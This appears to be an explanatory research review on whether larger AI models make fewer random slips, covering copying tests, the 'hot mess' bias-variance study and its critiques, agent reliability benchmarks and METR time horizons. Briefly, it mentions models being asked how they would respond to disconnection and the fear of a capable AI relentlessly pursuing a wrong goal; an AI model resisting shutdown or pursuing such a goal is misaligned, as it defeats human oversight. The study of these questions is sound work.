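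Frontier models copy random strings of up to 3,000 letters almost flawlessly in Guo and colleagues' tests, but they struggle with repetitive text. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* tested five models in June 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models had to copy strings made of two symbols and turn 200 to 500 simulated measurements, many of them periodic, into a Python list. All five failed on a substantial fraction of the inputs, and accuracy on longer ones often fell well below 50%. At least three of the models had thinking switched off or set low, so the results are weak evidence of how well they would copy with more reasoning.

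The same paper has a more controlled comparison of model sizes. The researchers trained small models of three sizes with the same method, then gave them extra training in copying. Some models used standard RoPE, and others used a version that records each token's row and column, so that a symbol and its copy share a column number. The table shows the percentage of strings copied exactly. In the "uneven" strings, one symbol is much more common than the other, and the "nested" strings repeat themselves at several scales.

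| Parameters | Standard, uneven (length 2,000) | Standard, nested (length 1,000) | Row and column, uneven (length 2,000) | Row and column, nested (length 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.8% | 19.6% | 69.2% | 97.9% |
| 730 million | 11.0% | 12.4% | 74.6% | 78.4% |
| 1.4 billion | 26.8% | 15.5% | 100.0% | 66.0% |

Changing how the models recorded position helped far more than quadrupling their size, even though the larger models also had more training text. On nested strings, the larger row-and-column models did worse. Similarly, Guo and colleagues found that their six-layer models with RoPE copied 97% of random strings of about 2,000 letters but only 26% of strings that repeated one letter, with wide variation between training runs. A two-layer model half as wide that recorded position another way copied every string of both kinds.

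These models are tiny by current standards, so the lack of a clear size effect may not hold at larger scales. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 commercial and open models in 2025, partly by having them reproduce a long series of repeated words with one different word in it. Greyling reports in *LLM Context Rot* that all four model families got worse as the text grew longer, but larger Qwen models held up better than smaller ones.

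None of these tests measures ordinary typing errors in a model's own writing. To measure those, a researcher would need to give several sizes of one model the same writing tasks, with the same temperature and truncation settings, and count the wrong characters per million tokens. Copying tests are a harsh substitute because they use strings that grammar and meaning don't help a model predict.

### One wrong character

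A reader who sees "recieve" in an email can tell what the writer meant from the rest of the word and the sentence. A computer, however, uses a file path exactly as written. If an agent writes "/backups/2025" instead of "/backups/2026" and the first folder doesn't exist, the computer returns an error message and the agent can try again. If both folders exist, the command runs on the wrong one with no error message, which can do serious damage if the command deletes files.

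Haque and colleagues worry most about this silent kind of error. A program with one entry missing from a list of blocked addresses still runs, and may pass its tests. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports similar damage when 19 models edited documents in 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted 25% of the content on average, and the other models did worse. The errors were sparse and severe, rather than spread evenly at about 1.4% per interaction. Editing takes judgement, so some of this damage must come from mistakes rather than slips.

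A model is more likely to fix an error if something draws attention to it, such as an error message, a failed test or a word that plainly doesn't fit the sentence. It also needs somewhere to make the correction, for example in written reasoning, because a model that has to reply with code alone can't delete what it has already written.

Anthropic said its own tests missed the 2025 bugs partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, according to a statement quoted in Willison's blog post *Anthropic*. Tests that score only the final result will therefore undercount wrong tokens, and a model that gets better at recovering will seem to make fewer of them even if e stays the same.

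Haque and colleagues recommend that the model use an ordinary program to copy long or critical strings and verify the result with a checksum, a short code calculated from the data that almost certainly changes if any character does. An agent that copies a file with a command instead of retyping it has far fewer chances to slip, so better planning can reduce slips even if the model is no better at copying.

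## Asking the same question many times: do larger models err more at random?

When a model usually gets a question right, its occasional errors on that question are probably slips. Researchers can look for such errors on a large scale by asking a model the same question many times and comparing only its final answers. A study from early 2026 found that on hard questions, the share of errors that are random stays the same or grows as models get larger. A later analysis of the same data found that larger models make random errors less often. Both can be true because the share also depends on how often models make other kinds of errors.

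### The hot mess hypothesis

The study grew out of a conjecture about intelligence in general, which the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) called the hot mess theory. He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, meaning that their behaviour fits the pursuit of one consistent goal less well. He was questioning a common fear that a very capable AI system with a slightly wrong goal would pursue it relentlessly. If his theory is right, such a system would more often fail erratically and undermine its own efforts.

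Sohl-Dickstein's evidence was an informal survey of 14 acquaintances with research backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed AI models, animals, people and organisations. One group then ranked the 60 entries by intelligence, and another by coherence. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the more intelligent entries tended to rank as less coherent. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein called the results suggestive rather than definitive. In a footnote, he restated the hypothesis in terms of statistical bias and variance, which researchers can measure.

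### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, made that measurement, with Sohl-Dickstein among the team. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from each model. Bias is the gap between a model's typical answer and the right one, so it is large when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Variance is how far individual answers scatter around the typical one. Together they make up the whole error:

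error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if every error is perfectly consistent and 1 if all the error comes from variance.

The Brier score, one of the paper's scoring methods, gives a simple example. Suppose the right answer to a question is A, and a model chooses A in 70% of attempts and B in the rest. The target is 1 for A and 0 for B. A right attempt has no error, and a wrong one has an error of 1² + 1² = 2, so the average error is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The model's average answer is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. It misses the target by 0.3 on each option, so bias² is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The remaining 0.42 of the average error is variance, so error-incoherence is 0.42 / 0.6, or 70%.

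Hägele and colleagues ran three main kinds of test:

- **Multiple-choice questions.** GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and MMLU covers general knowledge. The 30 attempts at each question used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three attempts per set.
- **Software repairs.** In SWE-bench, an agent fixes reported faults in real software, and small programs called unit tests check the result. Each model attempted 500 repairs 30 times.
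- **A synthetic optimiser.** The researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function.

They also asked the models safety questions, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

### Longer reasoning and more scatter

The clearest result is that when the researchers grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them, the groups with longer reasoning had higher error-incoherence. In SWE-bench, error-incoherence also rose with the number of actions. But models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend.

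The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question, separating those with more reasoning than the median from those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer attempts. By contrast, giving the models a larger reasoning budget raised accuracy, and it slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

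Slips could produce more scatter in longer attempts, because each extra step is another chance to drop a digit or misread a line. The LessWrong post *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long argument can make a plausible case for more of the options than a short one can, which would be a property of the questions rather than the models. A model may also reason for longer when it is uncertain between two answers, in which case the scatter comes from that uncertainty rather than from slips. The comparison within questions does not rule out any of these explanations.

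### Larger models on easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues gave MMLU questions to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They sorted the questions by difficulty into equal groups, using how long the largest model reasoned as the measure. Larger models were more accurate. As size increased, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the researchers call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. Bias fell at a similar pace in every group, while variance fell much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but in Llama 3 models error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

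Faulty answer keys may explain some of the fall in the random share of errors on easy questions. Hägele and colleagues assume every key is correct, but Vendrow and colleagues found many wrong ones in popular benchmarks. When a key is wrong, a good model gives the same correct answer every time and is marked wrong every time, which counts as a perfectly consistent error. Suppose wrong keys produce 2 errors per 100 answers, and random errors fall from 6 to 1 per 100 as models grow. The random share then falls from 75% (6 of 8) to 33% (1 of 3), even if the larger model makes no consistent errors of its own.

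The synthetic optimiser gave the most regular trend. As the models grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell much faster than variance. However, the variance came from using 4,096 different starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same one. The software always chose the most likely token, so a second run from the same starting point should have followed the same path. This makes the result weak evidence about whether a model would succeed if it tried the same problem again.

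### Averaging several attempts

Scatter has a remedy that consistent error does not. If E attempts are independent, the variance of their average is 1/E of the variance of a single attempt, while the bias stays the same. Suppose that bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.2:

| Attempts averaged | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 33% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 11% |

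Hägele and colleagues tested the rule by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell roughly as 1/E, where E is the group size, as the theory predicts. Meyerson and colleagues relied on the same independence between answers when they used voting to complete a million-move puzzle. Averaging is less useful for an agent that acts in the world, because it usually can't undo a mistake such as deleting the wrong folder.

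### How the scoring treats an occasional error

Later in 2026, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues re-examined the raw data on model size for *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They found that the main measure gives odd results when each answer is a single letter, as in those comparisons.

The main measure uses logarithms instead of the Brier score's squares. It turns each attempt into a list of probabilities, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The logarithm of 0 is infinite, so the software replaces each 0 with a tiny number, 10⁻¹². The negative natural logarithm of that number is about 27.6, which Graham and colleagues call L. Let g be the fraction of attempts that give the right answer, and m the fraction that give the model's most common answer. Their approximate formulas follow in three steps:

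1. A right attempt costs almost nothing and a wrong one costs about L, so error ≈ (1 − g)L.
2. To find the typical answer, the method averages the logarithms for each option. An option that the model chooses in a fraction p of attempts gets an average of about −(1 − p)L. The method then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, which adds about (1 − m)L to every logarithm. The right answer ends up at about −(m − g)L, so bias² ≈ (m − g)L.
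3. Variance is what remains: (1 − g)L − (m − g)L = (1 − m)L.

Dividing variance by error cancels L:

error-incoherence ≈ (1 − m) / (1 − g)

If the most common answer is the right one, m equals g and the result is 1, however rarely the model errs. Graham and colleagues ran the original code on invented sets of nine answers to show the consequences:

| The model's nine answers | Error-incoherence |
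|---|---|
| 8 right, 1 wrong | 1.000 |
| 1 right, 8 giving the same wrong answer | 0.125 |
| 4 right, 3 for one wrong answer and 2 for another | 0.997 |
| 3 right, 3 for each of two wrong answers | 0.940 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible incoherence score. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125, although its answers vary exactly as much. Even a model that spreads its answers evenly over the three options scores slightly lower than the first model.

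The same effect occurs without logarithms. With the Brier score and two competing answers, error-incoherence equals the fraction of attempts that are right, as in the earlier example, where both were 70%. The first two rows of the table would score 0.889 and 0.111. The same is true of the SWE-bench formula: a unit test that the agent's repair passes in 27 of 30 runs has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that it passes in 3 of 30 has 0.1.

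The arithmetic behind these scores is correct. If a model usually answers a question correctly, its remaining errors on that question all come from scatter. But a high score does not mean that the model's answers scatter a lot.

Over a whole set of questions, the formula for error-incoherence becomes the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. The flip rate is the fraction of all answers that differ from the usual one, so error-incoherence is roughly the flip rate divided by the error rate. It rises whenever the error rate falls faster than the flip rate. It is not exactly the share of errors that are random, because a model that is usually wrong can flip to the right answer.

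### Four other measures of the same answers

Graham and colleagues scored the same data in four other ways. The examples use a model that gives one answer eight times out of nine:

- Answer entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the options, and is zero if they never vary. Here it is about 0.35.
- Self-disagreement is how often two attempts at the same question differ. Here it is 22%, or 8 of the 36 possible pairs.
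- Flip rate is how often an answer differs from the model's most common one. Here it is 11%.
- "Lapse rate" is how often a model misses a question that it usually gets right. It is also 11% here if the usual answer is right. The name is potentially confusing, because it covers any such error and not only forgotten steps.

The first three ignore the answer key, so they come out the same whether the model's usual answer is right or wrong.

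On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Error-incoherence was higher for the largest model in Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The four measures also fell on GPQA, both on the full set and on its hardest fifth. These results compare only the smallest and largest models in each family, so they don't establish a steady decline across the sizes in between.

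Tests with altered prompts give similar results. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters answered paraphrased versions of the same questions. Larger models were more consistent, and switching on reasoning also helped, but answers still varied considerably. *Who Flips?* (2026) uses "flip" in a different sense, to mean that a model abandons its answer after reading a counterargument. Larger models were sometimes less likely to flip than smaller ones in the same family, but size did not predict flipping across families.

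### A worked example with ten questions

Flips can become rarer while their share of errors more than doubles. In an invented example, a weak model and a strong model each answer ten questions 100 times. The weak model always gives the same wrong answer to four questions and errs in 10% of its attempts at the other six. The strong model always misses one question and errs in 5% of its attempts at the other nine.

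| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent errors per 1,000 answers | 400 | 100 |
| Flips per 1,000 answers | 60 | 45 |
| All errors per 1,000 answers | 460 | 145 |
| Flips as a share of answers | 6% | 4.5% |
| Flips as a share of errors | 13% | 31% |

The strong model is better in every respect, but its error-incoherence is higher, at 0.31 compared with 0.13 for the weak model. Most of its improvement over the weak model came from three questions that the weak model always got wrong.

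Those three questions also make the fall in flips look smaller than it was. On the six questions that both models usually get right, flips halved from 60 to 30. The strong model's other 15 flips were on the three questions where the weak model had no right answer to flip from. Slips can be missed in the same way, because when a model's plan is already wrong, a slip can't turn a right answer into a wrong one.

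### What the two papers dispute

The two papers hardly disagree about the data. In a blog post about their study, Hägele and colleagues say that both bias and variance drop as models get larger. By Graham and colleagues' formula, the variance in these tests is the flip rate multiplied by 27.6, so a fall in variance is nearly the same finding as a fall in the flip rate.

The disagreement is about what the ratio means. Graham and colleagues think it rises largely because accuracy improves, and they object to calling the rise a loss of coherence. They describe the earlier paper as claiming that coherence degrades with size, but its current abstract says only that the effect of size depends on the experiment and that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings".

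Some of that wording resulted from earlier criticism. In February 2026, the LessWrong user RobertM argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the results on size were mixed at best. He pointed out that error-incoherence fell with size for Gemma 3 on four of the five question groups. He also objected that a broken model counts as perfectly coherent if it always gives the same answer, and that a model with almost no error can count as highly incoherent.

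In a comment under RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors conceded that "coherence" had been a confusing label and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The conference listing for *The Hot Mess of AI* still calls the measure "incoherence", but the revised paper calls it "error-incoherence". The revised blog post describes the relationship between this measure and model intelligence as inconsistent.

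Hägele and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Graham and colleagues, but Sohl-Dickstein had already addressed the main point in his answer to RobertM. He wrote that the measure concerns the relative contribution of variance and is separate from the overall error rate. He defended the conclusion that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent on fixed tasks, and called the effect of task length "extremely robust". The re-measurement concerns model size and does not challenge much of the evidence on task length. Its formulas also do not directly apply to the frontier models in the main multiple-choice results, which gave a probability for every option instead of a single letter.

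Sohl-Dickstein and RobertM also disagree about the implications for AI safety. Sohl-Dickstein thinks trends in the make-up of errors are among the best available predictors of how very capable systems will fail, while RobertM thinks these experiments provide almost no evidence about such systems. The flip rate fell, and it is the relevant measure for the narrower question of whether random errors become rarer.

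### Why scatter is not the same as slips

A falling flip rate alone doesn't show that larger models make fewer slips, because habitual slips can recur every time and mistaken guesses vary. Bias therefore includes some slips, and variance includes some mistakes.

Bias also includes mistakes that a misleading question causes repeatedly. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models took a graduate economics exam with an irrelevant but tempting detail added to some questions. For models that reason by default, the detail lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points but hardly changed how consistent the answers were.

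Variance includes much besides slips. Hägele and colleagues changed the worked examples between attempts, so some of the scatter may reflect differences in those examples. Unlikely tokens picked by chance probably contributed little, at least for Qwen3, because the researchers sampled from at most the 20 most likely tokens, with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes most improbable ones. The scatter must then have come mainly from points where several continuations were reasonably likely.

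Graham and colleagues identify two further causes, ambiguity and indifference. If a question has two reasonable readings, a model may choose different ones on different runs and reason correctly from each. If a model has no preference between two options but has to pick one, trivial cues may decide its answer. In a study they cite, researchers added a neutral option to forced choices about whose lives to save, and GPT-4o picked it every time.

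To exclude both causes, they wrote 175 short questions that were either high-stakes or had clear answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Sixteen OpenAI and Anthropic models answered each question 20 times, and another model grouped the answers into incompatible positions. Each model held a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Some of the variation in other studies may therefore be harmless, but these questions take much less reasoning than GPQA, so the models had fewer chances to slip.

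Even the remaining failures can have different causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, distinguishes agents that lose track of something they read earlier, agents that never looked for the information, and agents that weighed everything and chose badly. The first failure is close to a lapse, and the other two are closer to mistakes. As a test, the post proposes repeating the crucial information just before the decision. If the agent then acts correctly, it had probably lost track of that information. The author expects losing track to be the most common cause but has not run the test.

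A model's usual answer can be hard to establish. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) compares pairs of runs in which GPT-4.1 mini answered the same question 50 times. On GPQA, when at least 98% of the answers in the first run agreed, the most common answer in the second run was still different 17% of the time. Random sampling alone is very unlikely to cause this, so some difference between the runs probably mattered. A flip rate from a single run would miss this variation.

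Guessing is the most serious complication, because a model guesses less as it learns more. Suppose a small model guesses evenly among four options on 20 questions out of 100, and slips in 2% of its attempts at the other 80. A guess differs from any given option three-quarters of the time, so 100 answers include about 15 flips from guessing and 1.6 from slips. A larger model guesses on only 5 questions and still slips in 2% of its attempts at the rest, which gives about 3.8 flips from guessing and 1.9 from slips. The flip rate falls by two-thirds, from 16.6% to 5.7%, with no change in the tendency to slip.

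Graham and colleagues' "lapse rate" avoids much of this problem, because a model that guesses evenly does not usually get the question right. The lapse rate also fell as models got larger, and it is better evidence than the flip rate that slips become rarer. But it can still include questions on which a model only leans towards the right answer. If a model half-remembers a fact and answers correctly 60% of the time, its errors in the other 40% are not slips. Counting only questions that a model answers correctly in at least 27 of 30 attempts would exclude most of these cases and leave few enough errors for someone to read the reasoning behind each one.

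## Running the same agent task many times

An agent's task can take dozens of steps, and a single slip may ruin the result. As with single questions, repeating the whole task helps to separate slips from lasting gaps in ability. Newer agents are much more accurate but hardly more consistent from one run to the next. This seems at first to conflict with another finding, that the length of task agents can complete has grown about as fast when measured at a high success rate as at a moderate one.

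### Fifteen models, five runs each

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, including GPT-4 Turbo, came out in early 2024, and the newest, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came out in spring 2026.

The agents attempted two sets of tasks, GAIA and tau-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that people find conceptually simple but that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In tau-bench, the agent handles airline customer service by talking to a simulated customer and updating a database, which must end up in the right state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the rest.

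Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so the remaining variation in those models came from sources such as rounding on busy servers. Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, so these ran on their default settings and may vary more for that reason alone.

The overall reliability score averages consistency between runs, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results), and robustness to rephrased instructions and faulty tools. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on tau-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

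Much of this consistency score has little to do with slips. For example, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in every run but in different orders, which lowers the score even if every order works. The most relevant part is outcome consistency, which depends only on whether each run succeeded.

### A score that rewards steady failure

Let p be the fraction of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task. The task's score is (2p − 1)², and outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks. With five runs, a task can score as follows:

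| Successes in five runs | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an earlier version of the paper gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, until four readers pointed out the error. The new formula still gives slightly high scores with so few runs. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but it averages 0.2 over five runs.

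The more serious problem is that the score treats success and failure alike. If three successive models complete a task 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, their scores are 0.64, 0 and 0.64. The second model looks far less consistent than the first, even though it succeeds more often, and the third looks no more consistent than the first. The flip rate has the same problem.

The published results fit this pattern. In Princeton's averages over both benchmarks, outcome consistency was 0.80 for an agent with 16.7% accuracy, 0.55 for one with 50.3%, and 0.87 for one with 79.0%. Rabanser and colleagues note that some agents are more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions, probably because they keep failing them.

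A consistent failure may come from the surrounding software rather than the model. While checking their software, the researchers found that a missing component had made agents fail every GAIA task with an Excel file. They fixed the problem for the final version, but until then those failures would have counted as perfect consistency.

### Two agents with the same accuracy

Two other measures treat success and failure differently. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Suppose that agent A always completes 80 of 100 tasks and never completes the other 20, while agent B completes each of the 100 tasks 80% of the time:

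| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

For agent B, pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 0.9997, and pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Agent B can do every task, so its failures look like slips. Agent A's failures look more like missing knowledge or wrong plans. Rabanser and colleagues found that real agents often fail to repeat their successes, which leaves a gap between the two measures.

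### Are smaller models steadier?

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, so their runs vary more. That may explain why their paths differ, but there is a simpler possible explanation for why their outcomes are less consistent. Smaller models may fail more tasks on every run, and the formula counts repeated failure as consistent.

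The comparison is also rough, because the study groups models as "efficient", "frontier" or "reasoning" rather than by number of parameters. The efficient group includes Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest model in the study, so a smaller model in this comparison is not always less capable.

The published scores can be used to estimate how often an agent fails a task after succeeding at it in another run, which is closer to a slip rate. If the agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance that one run succeeds and another fails is p(1 − p), which equals (1 − score) / 4. Dividing the average of this over all tasks by the agent's accuracy gives the chance of a failure after a success. Dividing it by the failure rate instead gives the chance of a success after a failure. With five runs, both results need multiplying by 5/4, because a run can't be compared with itself.

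The table applies this to the 15 agents on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, in three groups of five. It assumes the accuracy and consistency figures come from the same runs.

| Agents by GAIA accuracy | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Failure after a success | Success after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest five | 25.5% | 0.76 | 30% | 10% |
| Middle five | 44.3% | 0.68 | 23% | 18% |
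| Highest five | 72.0% | 0.79 | 9% | 23% |

Outcome consistency is nearly the same for the least and most accurate agents, and lower for those in between. But the most accurate agents are much less likely to fail a task that they have shown they can do. A larger share of their failures also look like accidents. When they fail a task, another run succeeds 23% of the time, compared with 10% for the least accurate agents. If all the failures that another run reverses were slips, the most accurate agents would make fewer slips, but slips would make up a larger share of their failures.

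Some failures after a success are not slips, however. A weak agent may solve a hard task once by a lucky guess and fail it later. Fewer lucky guesses could therefore explain part of the fall from 30% to 9%. Counting only tasks that an agent completes in at least four runs out of five would remove most of these cases, but it requires the results for each task. The models also differ between groups in size, generation and reasoning, so the table can't show which of these matters.

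The finding about smaller models is therefore weak evidence that they slip less. It does show that greater capability doesn't guarantee steadier results.

### Is reliability only capability by another name?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability as long as agents sometimes fail. They are answering the objection that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable, which they accept only for an agent that never fails. Such an agent is perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect, and researchers keep designing harder tests. Two agents that sometimes fail can have the same accuracy and still behave as differently as agents A and B.

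The GAIA results support this reply. GPT-5.5 had 62.8% accuracy, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model, and an outcome consistency of only 0.60. Another agent had 68.5% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.84. By the estimate above, GPT-5.5 fails about 20% of the time after a success, and the other agent about 7%. Their accuracy differs too little to explain this gap.

But the reply works best for agents with similar accuracy. It is still risky to compare the consistency of an agent that fails most tasks with that of one that passes most.

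### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Time horizons offer another way to compare moderate and high success rates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually work several times faster than people.

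In METR's original March 2025 paper, the 50% horizon doubled about every 207 days and the 80% horizon about every 204 days, though the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter. If models were reasoning better but slipping as often as before, the 80% horizon might grow more slowly than the 50% horizon, depending on how failures build up over a task.

### Ord's half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then declines exponentially with the length of the task, and its half-life is the 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. One reason to expect this is that a long task has many steps, and the agent could fail at any of them.

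This is the earlier horizon-length formula with human minutes in place of steps. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

success = 0.5^(t/h)

Setting the success rate to 0.8 gives t = h × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32h. The 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon, whatever the failure rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should have an 80% horizon of about 39 minutes. METR's ratio is higher, at four to six, so agents failed short tasks more often than the model predicts.

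Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible model, the Weibull distribution, which medical researchers often use to study survival:

success = exp(−(λt)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the overall failure rate, and k determines how that rate changes over time. If k is 1, the rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the early part is more likely to survive the rest. The ratio between the horizons becomes 3.1^(1/k), which is about 6.6 when k is 0.6.

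Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, compared with about 0.37 for people. More powerful models had a much lower λ, but he found no relationship between k and model size. He suggests that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, while AI agents continue to fail at random at a higher rate.

This changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he wrote that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate, because k was significantly below 1 for every model. Assuming a constant rate therefore makes agents look too reliable on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon and not reliable enough on longer ones.

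### Why the failure rate seems to fall

METR's data record whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong. The apparent decline in the error rate during a run comes from comparing short tasks with different, longer tasks, so it doesn't show that an individual agent becomes more careful as it works.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same decline. Suppose an agent has a constant 5% chance of failing per hour on half the tasks and a constant 65% chance on the other half. On average, it will complete 65% of one-hour tasks. If its chance of failing were 35% per hour on every task, it would complete 42% of two-hour tasks. It actually completes 51% because it still does well on the easy half, so its failure rate appears to fall over time even though it is constant on each task.

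Real tasks do differ in this way. METR reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an even chance of success, only about one task in 30 would have the same result in all six runs.

If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results, about two-thirds of its failures were on tasks it never completed. Those failures suggest it lacked a workable method, although a slip that recurs every time would look the same. Accidental slips could explain at most about the remaining third.

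*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a post by a writer with experience at METR, raises two further objections to the constant-failure model. The time a task takes a human may not be proportional to the number of steps it takes an agent, and simple versions of the model can't explain why agents have different time horizons in different fields. The writer still thinks random failures on individual steps are part of the explanation. Longer tasks may also require more judgement, specialist knowledge or planning of time and resources, and failures in these areas are mostly mistakes rather than slips.

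### Why equal progress can hide slips

The matching doubling times seem to suggest that slips and mistakes declined together, but they are weak evidence of this. Suppose that every task carries a fixed 10% chance of a slip, such as saving the result under the wrong filename, however long the task is. Other failures occur at a constant rate r per hour, so

success = 0.9 × exp(−rt)

The 50% horizon is ln(0.9 / 0.5) / r, and the 80% horizon is ln(0.9 / 0.8) / r. Their ratio is 5.0, in the middle of METR's original range, and it doesn't depend on r. If better reasoning halves r, both horizons double, even though the agent slips as often as before.

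A fixed 10% chance is probably too high, since it would also apply to tasks that take a person a few seconds. But the example shows that the two horizons can grow at the same pace even if this kind of slip doesn't become less common.

Slips that can happen at any point in a task, by contrast, would eventually stop the horizons from growing. If an agent completes 80% of its 70-minute tasks, slips can ruin at most 20% of them. This limit doesn't show that the agent slips less than its predecessors, which may have failed such tasks mainly because of bad plans.

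### Newer models and very easy tasks

Progress has since sped up. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, estimates that horizons are now growing about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every 110 days. On its current page, METR still describes the trends at 50% and 80% as very similar, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It gives no horizon there for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, two of the newest models in the Princeton study.

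For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between the two horizons looks much wider than before. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours. The adjusted figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth as long. At face value, this suggests that the model manages very long tasks but is still surprisingly unreliable on shorter ones.

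The size of the gap depends heavily on the curve, however. These approximate figures also come from working back from METR's adjusted results:

| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6's results | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 12.0 hours | 1.2 hours | 10 |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 10 |
| Standard curve, with at least 0.5% failures at any length | 11.2 hours | 1.3 hours | 9 |
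| Standard curve, with the same slope for every model | 8.4 hours | 1.6 hours | 5 |

The curve with the same slope for all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. It forces the ratio to be the same for all models, so it can't be used to test whether the gap has widened. But its success suggests that the separate slopes contain a lot of noise, and that Opus 4.6's unusual ratio may be partly due to that noise.

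Errors in the task lengths also widen the gap. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. A rough correction for this noise gives Opus 4.6 horizons of 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of six, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

The results most relevant to slips are a small number of failures on very easy tasks. METR refitted its standard curve after changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because failures on very short tasks no longer flattened the curve. A capable agent probably knows how to do such tasks, so these failures are good candidates for slips, though some may have other causes, such as a faulty task.

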